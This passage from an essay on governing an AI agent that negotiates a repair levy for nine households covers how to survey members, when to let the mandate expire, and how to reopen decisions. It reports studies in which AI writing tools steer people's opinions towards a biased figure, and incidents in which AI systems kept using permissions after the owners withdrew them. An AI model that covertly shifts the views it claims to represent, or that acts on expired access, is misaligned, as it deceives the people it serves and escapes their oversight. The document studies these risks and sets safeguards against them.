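Something similar may happen on the social network X, where users rate proposed corrections to misleading posts. A correction can lose its "helpful" status as new ratings arrive. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a correction that gained this status in about three hours. The corrected account then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on another platform to rate the correction unhelpful. The correction lost its status about a day later, although the timing doesn't prove that the subscribers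 caused this.

But a stable position can stop representing the members. If the agent keeps arguing for 20 euros until the end of June, it may spend two months working against five of the nine households. The association could require six votes to change the position, but this would favour the existing levy indefinitely. A better rule is to correct errors at once and otherwise keep the position until a second survey confirms the change. This also favours the existing position, but only until the second survey.

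In the meantime, the agent can say that the households voted for 20 euros in March and are voting again next week. It shouldn't say that they still want to pay 20 euros if it has good reason to think they don't.

### When members move towards their agent's report

Surveying members again may not reveal an agent's mistakes, because their new answers may reflect what the agent has been saying. If the agent mistakenly reports the group's position as 60 euros and some households come to accept that figure, the next survey will make the report look accurate.

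In an experiment that did not involve AI, people often accepted false reports of their own views. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people at Lund University mark on a tablet how far they agreed with political statements. The software secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. When participants reviewed their answers, they corrected only 48% of the altered ones.

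They then rated the same statements again. On a 100-point scale, their views on the altered statements had moved towards the false answer by about 13 points more than their views on the unaltered ones had changed. A week later the difference was still about 5 points. Among people who accepted a false answer, those asked to explain it changed their views more. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings. An agent that shows household members the wrong figure and asks for their reasons could therefore move their views towards that figure.

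People also often accept AI-written versions of their opinions without changing them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the United Kingdom to write down political opinions, then to edit an AI-written version until it reflected their view. They edited it only 23% of the time, although readers found the AI-assisted texts more extreme than those people had written themselves. In a follow-up, warning people about such distortions did not reliably change how often they edited. Members' approval of a text is therefore weak evidence that the agent has represented their views accurately.

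AI suggestions can change what people think as well as what they sign. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants wrote about social issues with an AI system that offered biased completions. The attitudes they expressed in a survey afterwards had moved towards the system's position.

#### How a small bias can grow

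Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models edit people's social media posts. The models mostly pushed the posts in a consistent direction on each topic, even with instructions to preserve their meaning. The researchers then added such a bias to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people average others' opinions but stay attached to their own starting point. If everyone gives the same weight to a report of the group's average, the group's real average settles at

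x̄ = [(1 − λ) x̄(0) + λ(1 − m)ν] / (1 − λm)

Here x̄(0) is the starting average, λ is the weight members give to the report, ν is the figure the AI system favours, and 1 − m is how strongly it pulls the report towards that figure.

Suppose the agent's model is biased towards 60 euros and pulls each monthly report a tenth of the way there (m = 0.9), and households give the report a weight of 0.8. The first report is 39 euros, which is 2.33 above the true average of 36.67. If this continues, the households' average rises to 43.33 euros and the agent reports 45. The gap between the report and the latest survey has shrunk from 2.33 to 1.67 euros, so the agent looks more accurate than it did at the start, although it has moved the households' average by 6.67 euros.

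The weights in this example are invented, and real members might stop trusting the agent. But the mixed groups that Chen and colleagues studied show that people adapt to AI agents. When agents made up a third or more of a group, people moved further towards the agents' way of describing a shape than the agents moved towards theirs. People in groups with 75% agents also said they agreed less with the final description than people in groups with few agents. They used the agents' language without being satisfied with it, so an auditor who checks only whether members repeat the agent's wording could wrongly conclude that the agent had succeeded.

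In groups with one agent for every seven people, the agents tended to adapt to the people instead, although with three agents this could be chance. The result may not hold for nine households with one agent, because that agent reports to every household, while each agent in the experiment talked to one partner at a time.

Members can have good reason to move towards a report. A household may learn that its neighbours are struggling and decide to ask for a lower levy. To measure how far members have moved, the association needs their original answers, and it should ask for new ones before it shows anyone the record or the agent's latest report. A large association could also survey a random half of its members before the agent's report goes out and the other half afterwards, then compare their answers. An association of nine households would learn very little from this comparison.

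### A renewal procedure

AI systems can keep permissions after the reason for them has gone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 reported incidents with AI systems. In 44 of them, a permission given for one purpose stretched to cover others or outlasted its original conditions. For example, Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from software repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The incidents come from public databases, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is, but these cases suggest that a mandate should expire by default.

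Trade unions in Britain already have mandates that expire, since a vote to strike authorises action only for a limited time. According to the UK government's *Repeal of the Trade Union Act 2016 factsheet*, the law now extends this period from 6 to 12 months. Slaughter and May's *From roadmap to reality* explains that older six-month mandates don't get the extra time automatically, so a union that wants 12 months has to ballot its members again.

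An association could adapt the idea as follows. No part of this procedure has been tested with an AI agent that represents a group.

| Part | What the association does for the levy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Ends the mandate on 30 June unless the households renew it | Existing practice for strike votes |
| Fresh answers | Asks each household for its figure and range before showing it the record | Indirect support from Strandberg and colleagues |
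| Early survey | Asks all nine households again if certain events occur | Untested proposal |
| Notice | Tells the owner and the city ten days before a new position takes effect | Existing practice for strikes |
| Reopening | Decides by cause whether an earlier decision can change | Untested proposal |

The group should hold an early survey if a household joins or leaves, if new information changes what the levy would pay for, or if a household reports a change that would move the agent's position by more than 5 euros. The change from 20 to 60 euros would trigger a survey under majority rule, but not under averaging or consensus.

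The survey should include everyone, because the members who volunteer a change may not be typical. Suppose one of the households that wanted 60 euros now wants 20 but hasn't told the agent, while the household that wanted 20 announces that it now wants 60. An agent that records only the announced change will report a majority for 60 euros. If it asks all nine, it will find that the median is still 20.

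Households can abuse expiry too. If renewal required an answer from every household, one that wanted no levy could end the mandate by ignoring the survey. Requiring five answers prevents any minority from doing this, as long as the agent also reports how far the missing answers could change the result. If fewer than five reply, the agent can tell the meeting the households' last position and when it lapsed, but it can't negotiate.

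#### Reopening past decisions

Once the owner, the city and the households have agreed on a levy, a change of mind shouldn't undo the agreement. Otherwise, the agreement would be worth little to the owner. The household that now wants 60 euros can argue for it at the next review. New tenants also have to wait until then, which is a little unfair to them, so the agreement should include a review date that isn't too far off.

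A group has a better reason to reopen a decision when the question itself has changed. If the parties agreed on 20 euros to patch the roof and the beams turn out to be rotten, their agreement doesn't cover the repair the building needs.

If the agent made an error, the association should apply the rule again with the correct figures. If the agent had recorded 90 euros for the household that wants 100, the median would still be 20, and the association would only need to correct the record. If it had recorded 60 for the household that wanted 20, it would have told the meeting that the majority view was 60. The association should then tell the other parties at once and ask to renegotiate future payments. It is harder to say who should pay for work the owner has already ordered in good faith, and the parties should settle that before the agent first speaks for anyone.

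### Clauses to add to a mandate

For the levy, the association could add:

> Keep every answer each household gives, with its date. If a household gives a new figure, ask whether the record was wrong or the household has changed its mind, and why. Correct an error at once, find every statement that relied on it, and tell the association and everyone who received those statements. If a household joins or leaves, if the repairs or their cost change, or if a changed answer would move your position by more than 5 euros, ask all nine households again before showing them any earlier figures. If the new answers would change your position, ask once more a week later, and change it only if both surveys agree. Give the owner and the city ten days' notice of the new position, and during that time say that the households have voted to change the old one. Do not reopen an agreed levy because a household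 has changed its mind, but ask the association whether to reopen it if the agreement relied on an error or on facts that have changed. This mandate ends on 30 June unless at least five households answer the renewal survey and most of those that answer vote to continue it.
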